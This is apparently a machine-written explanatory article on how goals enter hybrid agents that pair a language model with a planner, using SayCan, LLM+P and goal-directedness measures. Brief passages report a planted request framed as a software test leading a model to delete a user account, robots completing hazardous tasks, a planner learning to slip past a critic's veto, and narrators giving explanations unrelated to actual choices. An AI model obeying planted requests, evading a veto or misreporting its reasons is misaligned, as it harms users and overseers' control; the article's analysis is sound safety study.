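# Where goals are set in agents that combine a language model with a planner

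## Hybrid agents and the roles a language model can have in them

A hybrid agent is a robot or computer program in which a language model and at least one separate planning or control part both affect what the system does. For example, in a household robot that takes spoken requests, a language model interprets the request, and other software, trained on other data, moves the arm. Researchers have also built hybrid agents for video games and board games. The separate part can be a set of movement routines, a search procedure that compares possible moves, or a learned model that predicts an action's results.

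A plain chatbot's goals have fairly clear sources: the user's request and the developer's training and instructions. A hybrid agent has more places where a goal can enter. The same language model can pick the goal in one design and only describe it in another, and a diagram of the agent often doesn't show which it does. Keeping the agent's behaviour in line with what people want requires knowing this, because it determines which part to train, check or restrict.

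### The parts of a kitchen robot

The owner of a kitchen robot with wheels, a camera and one arm might say to it, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" The request comes from *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a robot system called SayCan.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. It can write an answer word by word, or it can score each sentence in a fixed list by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's words. Ahn and colleagues point out that a fluent answer to the spill might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no help if there isn't one in the room or the robot can't operate it. In both uses the model outputs only text or a score for text, and another part of the agent has to act on that output before anything in the kitchen moves.

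A learned skill is a controller trained to do one short task, such as picking up the sponge. It takes in camera images and outputs movements of the gripper (position, angle, opening and closing) and the wheeled base. Engineers train skills on human demonstrations (behavioural cloning) or by trial and error with a reward for success (reinforcement learning). A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends this idea to many tasks, using one network to turn camera images and a text instruction into robot movements.

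A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from the present state. Ahn and colleagues set the reward at 1 if a skill succeeds and 0 if it fails. With no discount for delay, the value is then the probability that the skill will succeed from the present state. "Pick up the apple" gets a high value when an apple is in view, whether or not anyone wants it, and a low value when the robot is crossing an empty room.

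A world model predicts what state will follow from an action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write it as a function that takes the current state and an action and returns the predicted next state, often with a predicted reward. Feeding each predicted state back into the function gives a forecast several steps long. For the kitchen robot, a world model might predict that pushing the glass ten centimetres to the left will make it fall to the floor.

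The planner compares possible actions or action sequences and picks one. To compare them it needs an objective, a quantity to make as large or as small as possible. In the standard version that Zidan and colleagues give, the objective is the expected sum of future rewards,

J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less.

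A made-up example shows how much the choice of plan depends on the objective. Suppose the objective awards one point for a dry table, and ignore γ. The robot has two plans. Dragging a cloth across the whole table always dries it, according to the world model, but has a 60% chance of breaking the glass. Moving the glass first and then wiping dries the table 80% of the time and breaks the glass 2% of the time. The planner picks the first plan because its expected score is 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the second. Now the designers add a penalty of five points for a broken glass. The first plan's expected score falls to 1 − 0.6 × 5 = −2 and the second's to 0.8 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.7, so the planner picks the second plan, even though the world model's predictions haven't changed.

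Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, insist on keeping the world model and the planner separate, because anyone who treats them as one can no longer tell whether a failure came from wrong predictions or a wrong objective. Actual systems are often less clearly divided. Reinforcement-learning researchers often count the reward predictor as part of the world model, which places part of the goal in a component whose name suggests only prediction. The parts also don't each need their own kind of software. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), an agent that learns to play games, a language model serves as the world model and writes out the predicted next state and reward in ordinary sentences.

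### The forms a goal can take

A goal has to reach the acting part in a form that this part can use. Five forms cover most published designs.

| Form of goal | For the spilled drink | What the acting part does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Text instruction | "Wipe the table with the sponge" | A VLA turns the words and the camera image into movements |
| Reward function | 1 point if the table is dry, otherwise 0 | A planner or a training process looks for behaviour that earns the most reward |
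| Formal goal statement | dry(table) and in(glass, sink) | A planner searches for steps that make the statement true |
| Target image | A photograph of the clean table | A planner picks movements whose predicted result resembles the photograph |
| Hard-wired cost | A penalty for collisions, written into the code | A planner keeps the predicted penalty low, whatever the request |

Text is the least precise of these. "Wipe the table" leaves open where the glass should go, so the VLA's training determines that. Google DeepMind's robots work this way. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes an action model that takes instructions in unrestricted everyday language.

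A planner satisfies a formal statement exactly as written, including any mistakes in it. A common language for these statements is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) compares language models at writing it. Other systems use temporal logic, which can also express order over time, such as the requirement that a glass stay upright until it is in the sink.

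A photograph fixes every visible detail, even irrelevant ones such as the position of a mug, and can't mark which details matter. Unlike all the others, a hard-wired cost doesn't have to be sent. It is one kind of standing goal, a goal that designers write in advance, in code or in a prompt, and that holds across tasks.

### Four roles

The goal source is the part or person that decides which outcome the agent pursues. If a robot's owner asks it to get rid of a spill, the owner is the source. If nobody makes a request, but the robot's software prompts the language model with a camera image to suggest a useful chore, and the robot carries it out, the language model is the source. Designers are also the source of any standing goals they build into the agent.

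A goal translator turns someone else's goal into a form that the planner or controller can use. For example, when the owner mentions the spill, the language model outputs "dry(table)". *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) has a component with this name that converts a user's words into a temporal-logic formula and a short plain-language description of the goal.

An action critic judges proposed or finished actions and can block or repeat them. For example, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) might check the table after the robot wipes it and send the robot back if it is still wet. A model must be able to block or repeat actions to fill this role. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) makes a similar point about success detectors. If a detector only produces a score, another part of the system decides what to do with that score.

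A narrator reports decisions made elsewhere. For example, the planner has already picked the sponge, and the language model produces the sentence "I'm getting the sponge." A different narrator would change the sentence but not the arm's movements, at least at first. A narrator can still affect the outcome indirectly, because an owner who hears a misleading account of the plan may change the request.

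The source and translator roles are the hardest to tell apart, because instructions vary in how much they leave open. "Wipe up the spill" leaves little to decide. But when a language model turns "Make the kitchen nice for my parents" into a list of chores, it chooses most of the outcomes itself.

One model can hold several roles at once. The Gemini Robotics Team use a language model as an orchestrator, which splits a task into steps, hands them to a controller and decides when each is done, so it is both a translator and a critic. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, separate copies of GPT-4.1-mini act as translator and narrator, translating the user's goals for the planner and explaining its results to the user. Names are a poor guide to these roles. Grid Robotics complain that researchers apply labels such as "planner" and "orchestrator" inconsistently, and propose classifying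 a part by the decisions it makes, as shown by its outputs or by an experiment that replaces it.

### Why the location of the goal matters for safety

Developers train language models to decline harmful requests and to answer more carefully. Two well-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate outputs, and constitutional training, in which a model judges outputs against written principles. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) credits both with shaping how modern language models refuse. These methods change the language model's output, and the robot behaves differently only if some later step depends on that output.

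Suppose a child tells the kitchen robot to put a phone on the cooktop. If the language model is the translator and refuses, no instruction reaches the arm. If it is a critic, it can also stop the arm, provided it receives the planned movement in time. If it is only the narrator, the phone ends up on the cooktop even if the model refuses to describe what is happening.

VLAs start out as vision-language models. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes how developers usually train these models further on robot demonstrations. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether any sense of what is dangerous survives this training and affects the robot's movements. They built pairs of tasks that need nearly the same motion and differ only in whether the result is hazardous, such as plugging something into a harmless slot or into a power socket. They trained four VLAs on the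 safe versions alone and tested them on both. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the hazardous ones. On a real robot arm, with 100 trials per instruction and harmless stand-ins for the hazards, one model completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones.

A low success rate on a hazardous task doesn't mean the model refused it, either. In simulation, the same model finished the hazardous task in 33% of runs but came very close to finishing it in 61%, so in many of the runs that looked safe, the model had tried the task and failed.

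Training the robot to refuse through its movements did help. Chen and colleagues mixed in demonstrations in which the robot gets a hazardous instruction, approaches the scene and then returns to its resting position. Hazardous completions on the real arm fell to 0.4%, and success on the safe tasks held steady at 47.4%. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that training on actions suppresses or bypasses what the underlying language models had learned about hazards. The experiment doesn't show this, since nobody measured whether those models would have refused the same requests in words. Even so, it seems clear that a developer who wants the arm to refuse should train and test refusal in the arm's movements. This is more expensive than training and testing refusal in text. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* notes that feedback from physical trials is expensive to collect, and that a robot exploring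 unsafe behaviour can do physical damage.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) goes further and argues that no amount of training can make a model's actions safe. Li and Zhao reason that harmful text is harmful because of its words, so a model can learn to withhold it. An action, however, is harmful when it uses more authority than the user granted, and the model's input doesn't include what the user granted. They cite an earlier study in which a model trained to resist malicious instructions deleted a user account when a planted request presented the deletion as part of a software test. The model complied with attacks of this kind 78% of the time, while the same model without the extra training refused.

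The argument is too strong as a general claim. A designer can write the limits of the robot's authority into the prompt, and in the cooktop case the instruction and the camera image contain everything relevant, which is probably why training worked so well for Chen and colleagues. The argument is stronger when the robot, asked only to wipe the table, throws out a letter, because no camera image shows whether the owner would have allowed that. The failures that remained in simulation after the refusal training clustered in tasks where the safe and hazardous versions look almost alike, which is roughly what Li and Zhao would predict of a model that has learned surface cues.

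Their remedy is a mechanical check outside the model that compares each action with what the user has permitted. Grid Robotics likewise want hard limits on force and speed below the language model, so that safety never depends on its judgement alone. Such limits make the designers a source of goals again, whatever the language model outputs.

### Six designs

Six well-known designs give the language model quite different jobs.

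- In SayCan, Google's kitchen robot of 2022, a language model scores which skill suits the request and value functions score which skill would work.
- In Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind's family of robot models, an orchestrator hands sub-tasks in plain text to a VLA, the latest of which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced in November.
- In Voyager, an agent for the video game Minecraft, a language model proposes the next task and also writes the code that carries it out.
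- In Cicero, Meta's player of the negotiation board game Diplomacy, a planner picks the moves and a language model writes the messages to the other players.
- With V-JEPA 2, a world model that Meta trained on video, a planner looks for robot movements whose predicted result matches a target picture.
- In the objective-driven architecture that the computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed, a planner minimises costs that come from a dedicated module, part of which the designers fix in advance.

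## How to find out which part of an agent sets its goals

People who judge what caused an outcome tend to pick whatever acted last. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged an AI agent in which a language model interpreted the task and planned, and a second module carried out the plan. They rated the second module as the bigger cause, probably because it was closer to the outcome. With a robot, this habit leads people to blame the parts that move it instead of the part that decides where it goes.

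It works better to start from the objective and trace each piece of it back to the person or part that put it there.

1. Write down the objective that the agent uses when it picks an action. For a planner, this is a formula or a piece of code. A VLA has no formula to read, so write down the instruction it receives and what its training rewarded.
2. Find who supplies each term, including weights and thresholds. A constant in the code comes from the designers. A number that the language model writes afresh for each request comes either from the model or from the person whose words it is translating.
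3. Find who can change the objective while the agent runs. The owner might do it by speaking, an operator by editing a settings file, and a language model by rewriting its own list of tasks.
4. Find who can block an action, and what happens next. Some agents try their second choice after a block and others stop.
5. Find who declares the task done. If a checker accepts a parcel left outside in the rain, "deliver the parcel" has come to mean "leave it near the door".
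6. Confirm the answer with a replacement test. Swap or remove one part, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the agent pursues something different.

An agent's goals usually come from several sources. For example, the owner may choose the destination, the designers may set a penalty for collisions, and the language model may fill in whatever the request left open.

People rarely count the planner among the parts that set an agent's goals, because it can in principle serve anyone's goal. The forum post *decomposing agency capabilities without desires* treats planning ability as a function that takes in a situation and a goal and returns an action. It also warns that a planner may have its own biases, or motives that its developers inserted. One place to look for bias is the set of options the planner considers. A kitchen robot whose planner never considers tilting a glass will never pour out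 a drink, even though nothing in its objective forbids it. Any write-up should therefore include these options alongside the objective.

### A robot and a flower bed

Suppose a garden robot has to take a parcel to the shed, either by a short cut through a flower bed or by a longer path. Its planner gives points for delivery and deducts some for delay, so the short cut scores 10 and the path scores 8. Whether the robot goes through the flowers depends on the job its language model has.

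As the narrator, the language model generates a statement that the robot will be careful with the flowers, but the robot drives over them. As the critic, the model rates each proposed route from 0 to 1, and the software blocks any route rated below 0.5. It rates the short cut 0.2, so the robot goes round. As the translator, the model turns the owner's added instruction, "and mind the flowers", into a penalty of 5 for crossing the bed. This lowers the short cut's value from 10 to 5, so the robot takes the way round, which is worth 8. As the source, the model is given no request. The software prompts it for a useful job, it proposes watering the flower bed, and the parcel is not delivered.

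If we replace the language model with one that gives the flowers no weight, the new model rates the short cut at 0.9, writes a penalty of 0 and, when asked for a job to do, proposes sweeping the patio.

| Role of the language model | With the original model | After the swap | Does the choice flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator | Short cut | Short cut | No |
| Critic | Way round | Short cut | Yes |
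| Translator | Way round | Short cut | Yes |
| Source | Waters the flower bed | Sweeps the patio | Yes, and the task changes too |

The swap identifies the narrator but gives the same result for the critic and the translator. Changing the planner's numbers distinguishes those two. If an urgent parcel raises the short cut's value to 14 and leaves the way round at 8, the translator's penalty lowers the short cut only to 9, so the robot drives through the flowers. The critic still blocks it. If someone locks the gate on the path, the robot with the penalty crosses the flower bed because that scores 5 and standing still scores 0, while the critic keeps the robot where it is. An owner who cares more about the flowers than about any parcel therefore needs the critic's veto.

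Another experiment tests whether the penalty is a translation of the owner's words. The language model stays the same, but the owner's words change to "the flowers are dead, drive over them if you like." If the penalty disappears, the model was translating. If the model writes a penalty of 5 whatever the owner asks, the penalty comes from the model or its prompt rather than from the owner.

### When a swap changes nothing

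If removing a part doesn't change the agent's choice, that is weaker evidence than if it does. Suppose the garden robot has both the penalty and the veto. Without the veto, the way round still outscores the short cut by 8 to 5. Without the penalty, the veto still blocks the short cut. The robot goes the way round in both cases, so someone who tests one part at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

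The same thing happens inside a single language model. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on attention heads, the components that move information from one place in a text to another. When the experimenters blocked 122 heads that carry goal information, so that these heads couldn't read the description of the next sub-goal, the model still carried out the sub-goal about as well as before because other heads made up for the blocked ones. When they blocked 250 heads, its performance fell sharply.

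The remedy is to test parts in combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), a study of how parts of language-model agents interfere with one another, covers all 32 combinations of five parts (planning instructions, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-review). For most hybrid agents, it is probably enough to test combinations of the parts that affect the same outcome, such as all those that affect the flowers.

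A replacement can also be less capable than the original. If the new language model writes garbled instructions and the robot gets stuck halfway, the robot has failed at its old goal rather than taken up a new one. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate to a goal on grids of varying difficulty. Its performance varied with the difficulty, even though its task stayed the same. They also found that the model had a rough internal map of the agent's position and the goal's, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. They argue for examining a model's internals as well as its behaviour. When nobody can examine the internals, it helps to record where the robot was heading as well as whether it arrived.

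### Influence without a goal

Replacement tests also give false positives, because replacing a part can change the agent's action even if that part doesn't set a goal. Suppose the garden robot has a terrain model that estimates its chance of getting through wet soil. After rain, the estimate for the flower bed is 0.7. If a failed crossing scores 0, the short cut has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Going round scores 8, so the robot goes round. If the terrain model is replaced with one that outputs 0.95, the short cut's expected value rises to 9.5 and the robot takes it.

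*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes agents from other systems, roughly, by whether they would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

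Their main example is a mouse on ice. It stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenters put the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that has had time to learn this goes left. If they make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, it also goes left. So the mouse's choice responds to both the ice and the cheese.

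To find out whether the mouse cares about its position or the cheese for its own sake, the experimenters cut the link between the two, so that where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether it eats. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. The model includes no effects of the cheese, so no similar cut can remove the mouse's response to it. Kenton and colleagues call a dependence that survives such a cut "terminal".

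The same test works on the garden robot if we set the value of delivery to 0. The terrain estimate then has no effect, because 0.7 × 0 and 0.95 × 0 are both 0. The penalty still matters, because crossing the bed scores −5 and going round scores 0. So the penalty is part of the robot's goals, and the terrain estimate only affects how the robot pursues them.

Two parts can also pursue a goal together when neither seems to pursue it alone. In an actor-critic system in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. (Unlike an action critic, this critic can't block anything.) The critic is trained only to predict accurately. Kenton and colleagues discuss a diagram that shows the critic as the only agent, which wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. A language model that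 only supplies accurate scores plays a similar role to the critic when a planner maximises those scores.

Anyone listing who can block an agent's actions should also find out whether the planner learns from being blocked. Kenton and colleagues find that the best policy for an agent whose decisions a human can override generally depends on how the overriding works. If the garden robot's planner learns from being blocked, it may discover a route along the edge of the bed that the critic rates at 0.55.

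Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenters must be able to make each part of the system follow any rule they like. That is feasible in some simulations but mostly impossible with a physical robot in a garden. The answer also depends on which variables the experimenters include. If they leave out the owner's words, the language model's penalty looks like an original goal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that every measurement of agency depends on such choices.

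The procedure also cannot separate two agents that share a goal. It treats a person and a robot that both work towards what the person wants as one agent. Tests of a hybrid agent therefore need cases in which the candidates' goals lead to different actions. The flower bed is useful because the quickest route is not the kindest one.

### Scoring how well a goal explains behaviour

The procedure in *Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. The idea is that a system is goal-directed to the extent that the hypothesis "it is pursuing this goal" predicts what it does better than chance. For a single choice among n options the score is

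G = max over β of E[ log p(d | s) ] − log(1/n), where p(d | s) is proportional to exp(β · U(d, s)).

Here s is the situation, d is the option the system actually takes, and U(d, s) is how much that option is expected to achieve under the proposed goal. E averages over the system's actual behaviour. β is how reliably an imagined agent pursuing the goal picks the better option, and at β = 0 it picks at random. The formula uses whichever β best predicts the system's behaviour, so a system that pursues the goal clumsily still counts as pursuing it.

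For example, suppose a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its choice has an average log probability of −0.50, and a coin flip has −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

The garden robot's scores show which trips are worth recording. Suppose the robot always goes round the flower bed, although the short cut across it is always quicker. "Spare the flowers" then scores 0.69. So does "be quick", because a system that reliably does the worst thing for a goal gets the same goal-directedness score as one that reliably does the best. Now suppose the robot also makes an equal number of trips to another door, for which the way round is quicker by the same margin, and still avoids the bed every time. "Spare the flowers"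 still scores 0.69, but "be quick" drops to 0 because it predicts the robot's choices no better than chance.

The score can also show that a goal comes from outside. Suppose a robot's owner says "shed" or "gate" equally often, and the robot goes to whichever place the owner names. The score is 0 for any goal defined only by where the robot ends up, because no such goal predicts its behavior better than chance. For the goal "be where the owner said", the score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, in general, the goal-directedness of an instruction-following agent shows fully only if the variables that define the goal include the instruction.

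MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. A narrator therefore scores zero with respect to the flowers, however often it mentions them. Any system that chooses its sentences deterministically gets the maximum score with respect to those sentences, which is why they see little point in scoring a language model against the text it outputs.

Behaviour gives less evidence of an easy goal than of a hard one. In a small grid world, the best possible policy scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal and 18.9 when four squares did. Computing the score requires running different policies in the agent's environment, and the score can be misleadingly low if the agent pursues a goal that nobody thought to measure. The score describes behaviour only in the situations tested, so a robot that avoids tulips in May may still drive over bulbs in January.

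In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. One of their reasons is that the same behavior can fit several goals, some broader than others. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese or relief from hunger. A robot that avoids the flower bed could be sparing the flowers, avoiding soft ground or keeping its wheels clean. They add that when two agents respond to each other's choices, inferring either agent's goal quickly becomes computationally intractable.

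Their objection is strong for goals hidden in a neural network's weights. It is much weaker where a planner's code contains a line that subtracts 5 for crossing a marked area, because anyone can read what the line covers. In a hybrid agent, the objection therefore applies mostly when the language model is the source of the goal. Even then, an owner can find out which part to replace to keep the robot off the bed without settling what the robot's goal "really" is.

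### Speech, training and prompts

An agent's explanation of an action may not reflect how the action was chosen, though it is tempting to assume that it does. The garden robot goes around because the soil is wet, but when someone asks why, its language model generates the answer that it wanted to protect the flowers. This answer is fluent and fits what the robot did, but it played no part in the choice of route. Even when one language model produces both the explanations and the actions, it can contain information that doesn't affect the actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which studies an agent in a grid world described in text, therefore tests separately whether information is present in the model and whether it controls what the agent does.

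Another mistake is to confuse what sets an agent's goals during training with what sets them while it runs. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference with a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so by their definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, they say that most policies learned by reinforcement learning are agents only when taken together with their training process, because the policies stay fixed once training ends.

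If engineers trained the garden robot's driving policy with a reward for speed, deleting the reward function from the finished robot changes nothing, but retraining the policy with a reward for unbroken stems might change every route. A replacement test on the finished robot therefore can't detect the engineers' influence, and a second test, with retraining, is needed. Even so, the engineers who chose the reward may have no way to stop the robot once it is in somebody's garden.

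Finally, a standing goal in a prompt is easy to overlook. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* describes how, in many agents, the software calls a language model with a written goal. Suppose the designers' prompt for the garden robot contains the line "never damage plants", and the owner, who has never seen the prompt, asks only for the parcel to go to the shed. The language model writes the penalty of 5. A log of the owner's requests contains nothing about flowers, so the model looks like the source of a goal that came from the prompt.

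Swapping only the model corrects this, provided the new model also follows the prompt and so writes the same penalty. If the tester replaces the model and its prompt together, as happens when someone installs a rival product, the penalty may vanish, and the tester would then wrongly attribute the designers' rule to the model. The tester also needs to change the prompt alone. If the tester deletes the line and keeps the original model, the penalty falls to 0 and the robot drives through the flowers. The designers can make that edit in a minute without retraining anything, so the result of the trace holds only for the prompt that the tester used.

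## SayCan and related systems: turning a request into skills, rewards or formal goals

SayCan is a convenient first example because its objective is one short formula and Ahn and colleagues published the results of removing parts of it. The robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a text label such as "find a sponge", and chooses among them as follows.

1. The owner gives an instruction, for example "I spilled my drink, can you help?"
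2. The language model scores every label on the list as the next step of an answer that begins "I would: 1." It can't propose anything that isn't on the list.
3. For every skill, a value function estimates the probability of success from the present state.
4. The software multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the largest product.
5. The software adds that skill's label to the answer and scores the list again, until the label "done" wins.

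Written as a formula, with "arg max" meaning the skill for which the product is largest,

chosen skill = arg max p(label | instruction) × p(success | state, label).

The multiplication rests on Ahn and colleagues' assumption that a skill advances the task with a probability equal to the language model's score if it succeeds, and never advances it if it fails. The product is then proportional to the probability that running the skill makes progress.

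In a made-up example, the language model scores "find a sponge" at 0.5 and "pick up the can" at 0.3 after the spill. With a sponge nearby, the chances of success are 0.8 and 0.9. The products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. If there is no sponge in reach, the chance of success for "find a sponge" drops to 0.1 and its product to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The robot then picks up the can, although the owner's words and the language model's scores haven't changed.

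The actual robot used a trained value function to estimate success for "pick up", but not for every skill. The designers fixed the estimate for "put down" at 1, because the language model already tended to choose it after a pick-up, and the estimate for "done" at 0.1. For "find", the robot knew in advance where each object was, and the estimate depended on the distance to it, up to a limit of 100 metres. Within one kitchen that estimate barely changes, so a missing sponge wouldn't have changed the choice in the way the example suggests.

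### Swapping the parts of SayCan

Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 instructions, and counted a plan or a finished task as a success if two of three human raters accepted it. In a mock kitchen, the robot planned 84% of the tasks correctly and completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, it planned 81% correctly and completed 60%, so the change of kitchen affected its choice of skills less than its execution of them.

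They also ran two experiments that work as replacement tests. In one they removed the value functions and let the language model's score decide alone. In the other they kept the value functions and replaced the language model, PaLM, with an older one called FLAN. Both models are long out of date, and the percentages matter now only as history. The pattern across types of instruction is more useful. These are the shares of correct plans in the mock kitchen:

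| Type of instruction | Full system | No value functions | FLAN instead of PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single skill | 100% | 73% | 67% |
| Reworded objects ("bring me a fruit") | 67% | 53% | 60% |
| Reworded actions ("restock the chips") | 100% | 87% | 80% |
| Every step spelled out | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Depends on where the robot is and what it holds | 64% | 18% | 64% |
| Crowd-sourced wording | 87% | 67% | 73% |
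| Many steps | 73% | 67% | 47% |
| All 101 | 84% | 67% | 70% |

Removing the value functions hurt performance most when the right step depended on the robot's situation, such as whether it already had the can in its gripper. Replacing the language model made no difference in those cases but hurt performance a lot on long tasks. Each row covers only 11 or 15 instructions, so different outcomes for a few plans would change these results. They are still consistent with the formula, which uses the language model to account for the request and the value functions to account for the state of the kitchen.

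Without a language model, the robot completed few or no tasks. It completed none when the researchers fed the whole instruction directly to the skill controller, and 9% when they matched the instruction to the most similar skill label. All of the tasks it completed were single-skill requests.

None of these tests showed the robot pursuing a different goal, since the raters judged only whether a plan suited the instruction. A small side experiment gives better evidence that the language model acts as a translator. It used three requests, each in English, Chinese, French and Spanish, and the robot planned 11 of the 12 correctly, as one would expect if the owner's meaning determines the plan.

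The translation leaves room for choice, though. When someone said they had just worked out and wanted a drink and a snack, the robot brought water and an apple, although the person hadn't asked for anything healthy. The designers' prompt also has some influence on the choice. In one of its worked examples, a request for "some snacks" leads to a Twix and some dried fruit. Ahn and colleagues found that examples which mention an object too often bias the scores for that object, so the robot's choice of snack may depend partly on a prompt its owner has never seen.

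The language model also determines when a task ends, and it often ended tasks too soon. Of the planning errors, 65% came from the language model and 35% from the value functions. On long tasks, most failures were early stops, as when the robot brought one of two objects and then chose "done", even though the formula is weighted against stopping. "Done" has a fixed value of 0.1, so it is chosen over a skill with a 0.9 chance of success only if the language model scores it more than nine times as high. Stopping at the right moment seems to have depended mostly on the prompt. In a text-only simulation with no examples in the prompt, the model planned about half of the requests correctly when it didn't have to decide when to stop, and only 10% when it did. With the full set of examples, it planned 88% correctly either way.

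SayCan cannot reliably detect when a skill has failed. If the can slips out of the gripper, "pick up the can" stays in the answer as a completed step, and only the next round of value estimates might reflect the problem. Ahn and colleagues describe *Inner Monologue* (2022) as building on SayCan by feeding results back to the language model as text, from success detectors, scene descriptions or people. More components can then influence when a step ends, and a person can redirect the robot halfway through a task. Later orchestrators also drop the fixed list of skills and send a VLA free-form instructions.

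### Why SayCan has no way to refuse

SayCan's formula multiplies a score for a skill's relevance to the request by a score for its feasibility. Neither score measures whether the robot should perform the skill at all. The value function, which supplies the feasibility score, is high for anything the robot can do, whether or not anyone wants it done.

The prompt doesn't fill this gap. The robot complies in every example and never warns the user or asks a question, and the skill list has no label for declining, warning or asking. The robot can avoid acting only by choosing "done" as its first step, and the fixed score of 0.1 for "done" makes that difficult.

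In the earlier example, a child asks a kitchen robot to put a phone on the cooktop. If the robot can pick up phones, it might do so even with a language model trained to refuse in conversation. The model might score "done" at 0.5 and "pick up the phone" at only 0.08, about six times lower. But multiplying by feasibility gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for "done" and 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072 for "pick up the phone", so the robot picks up the phone. Switching to a more careful model might not change the robot's behavior, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the new model was no more careful than the old one. A label such as "decline", with its feasibility fixed at 1 and the same score of 0.5, would have had the highest product, 0.5. The designers would also have needed examples in the prompt to show when to use it.

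SayCan also had trouble following the owner's prohibitions. Ahn and colleagues report that it struggled with negation, such as a request for a snack that isn't an apple, and they attribute this to the language models of the time. Results improved when they had the model write a short explanation of the request before scoring the skills. With that change, SayCan chose a lime soda when asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine. They report several such successes but no success rate.

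The robot's list of skills did restrict it. Without a skill for turning on the stove, it couldn't do so, whatever the language model's scores. But the designers chose skills with reliability in mind, and left out drawers at first because the robot was bad at opening them. When they later added drawer skills, they needed only the labels, estimates of success and a few more examples in the prompt, and didn't have to decide which drawers the robot should leave shut. The robot then planned all 21 drawer requests correctly and completed a third of them.

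Ahn and colleagues removed training recordings in which the robot hit something or disturbed unrelated objects. This can teach an arm to move gently, but not to keep a phone off a cooktop. In other designs, a separate model can block the chosen action.

### Goals written for a classical planner

Ahn and colleagues say SayCan's main limitation is its range of skills. Several systems from 2023 reduce this limitation by having the language model write the objective. A planner or training process then looks for behaviour that satisfies it.

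*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to turn a plain-language problem into PDDL, a formal planning language. GPT-4 writes a file with the objects, the starting state and the goal. A human expert supplies a second file with the rules for each action, such as what must be true before the robot can pick something up. A classical planner, which searches through sequences of actions by fixed logical rules, then finds a plan, and GPT-4 translates it into English.

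In their demonstration the owner wants a mustard bottle moved to the pantry and an empty soup can thrown away. The goal comes out as

at(mustard-bottle, pantry) and at(soup-can, recycle-bin),

together with an instruction to keep the total cost (here mostly distance) as low as possible. The robot has one gripper, and the can and the bin are both on the way to the pantry. The planner's solution is to carry the bottle to the side table, put it down, deal with the can, and pick the bottle up again, at a cost of 22. When GPT-4 planned the job without the planner, it took the bottle to the pantry first and came back for the can, at a cost of 31.

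The combination did far better than GPT-4 alone on standard planning problems, but its success varied by type of task. With a planner that guarantees an optimal plan, it solved 90% of the block-stacking tasks and 85% of those with storage crates, but none of those in which robots paint patterns on floor tiles. Liu and colleagues trace most of the failures to mistakes in the files that GPT-4 wrote. In the tile problems, for instance, GPT-4 left out which tiles were connected, so no sequence of moves could reach the goal. Without an example for GPT-4 to copy from, the combination solved no tasks in any of the seven domains.

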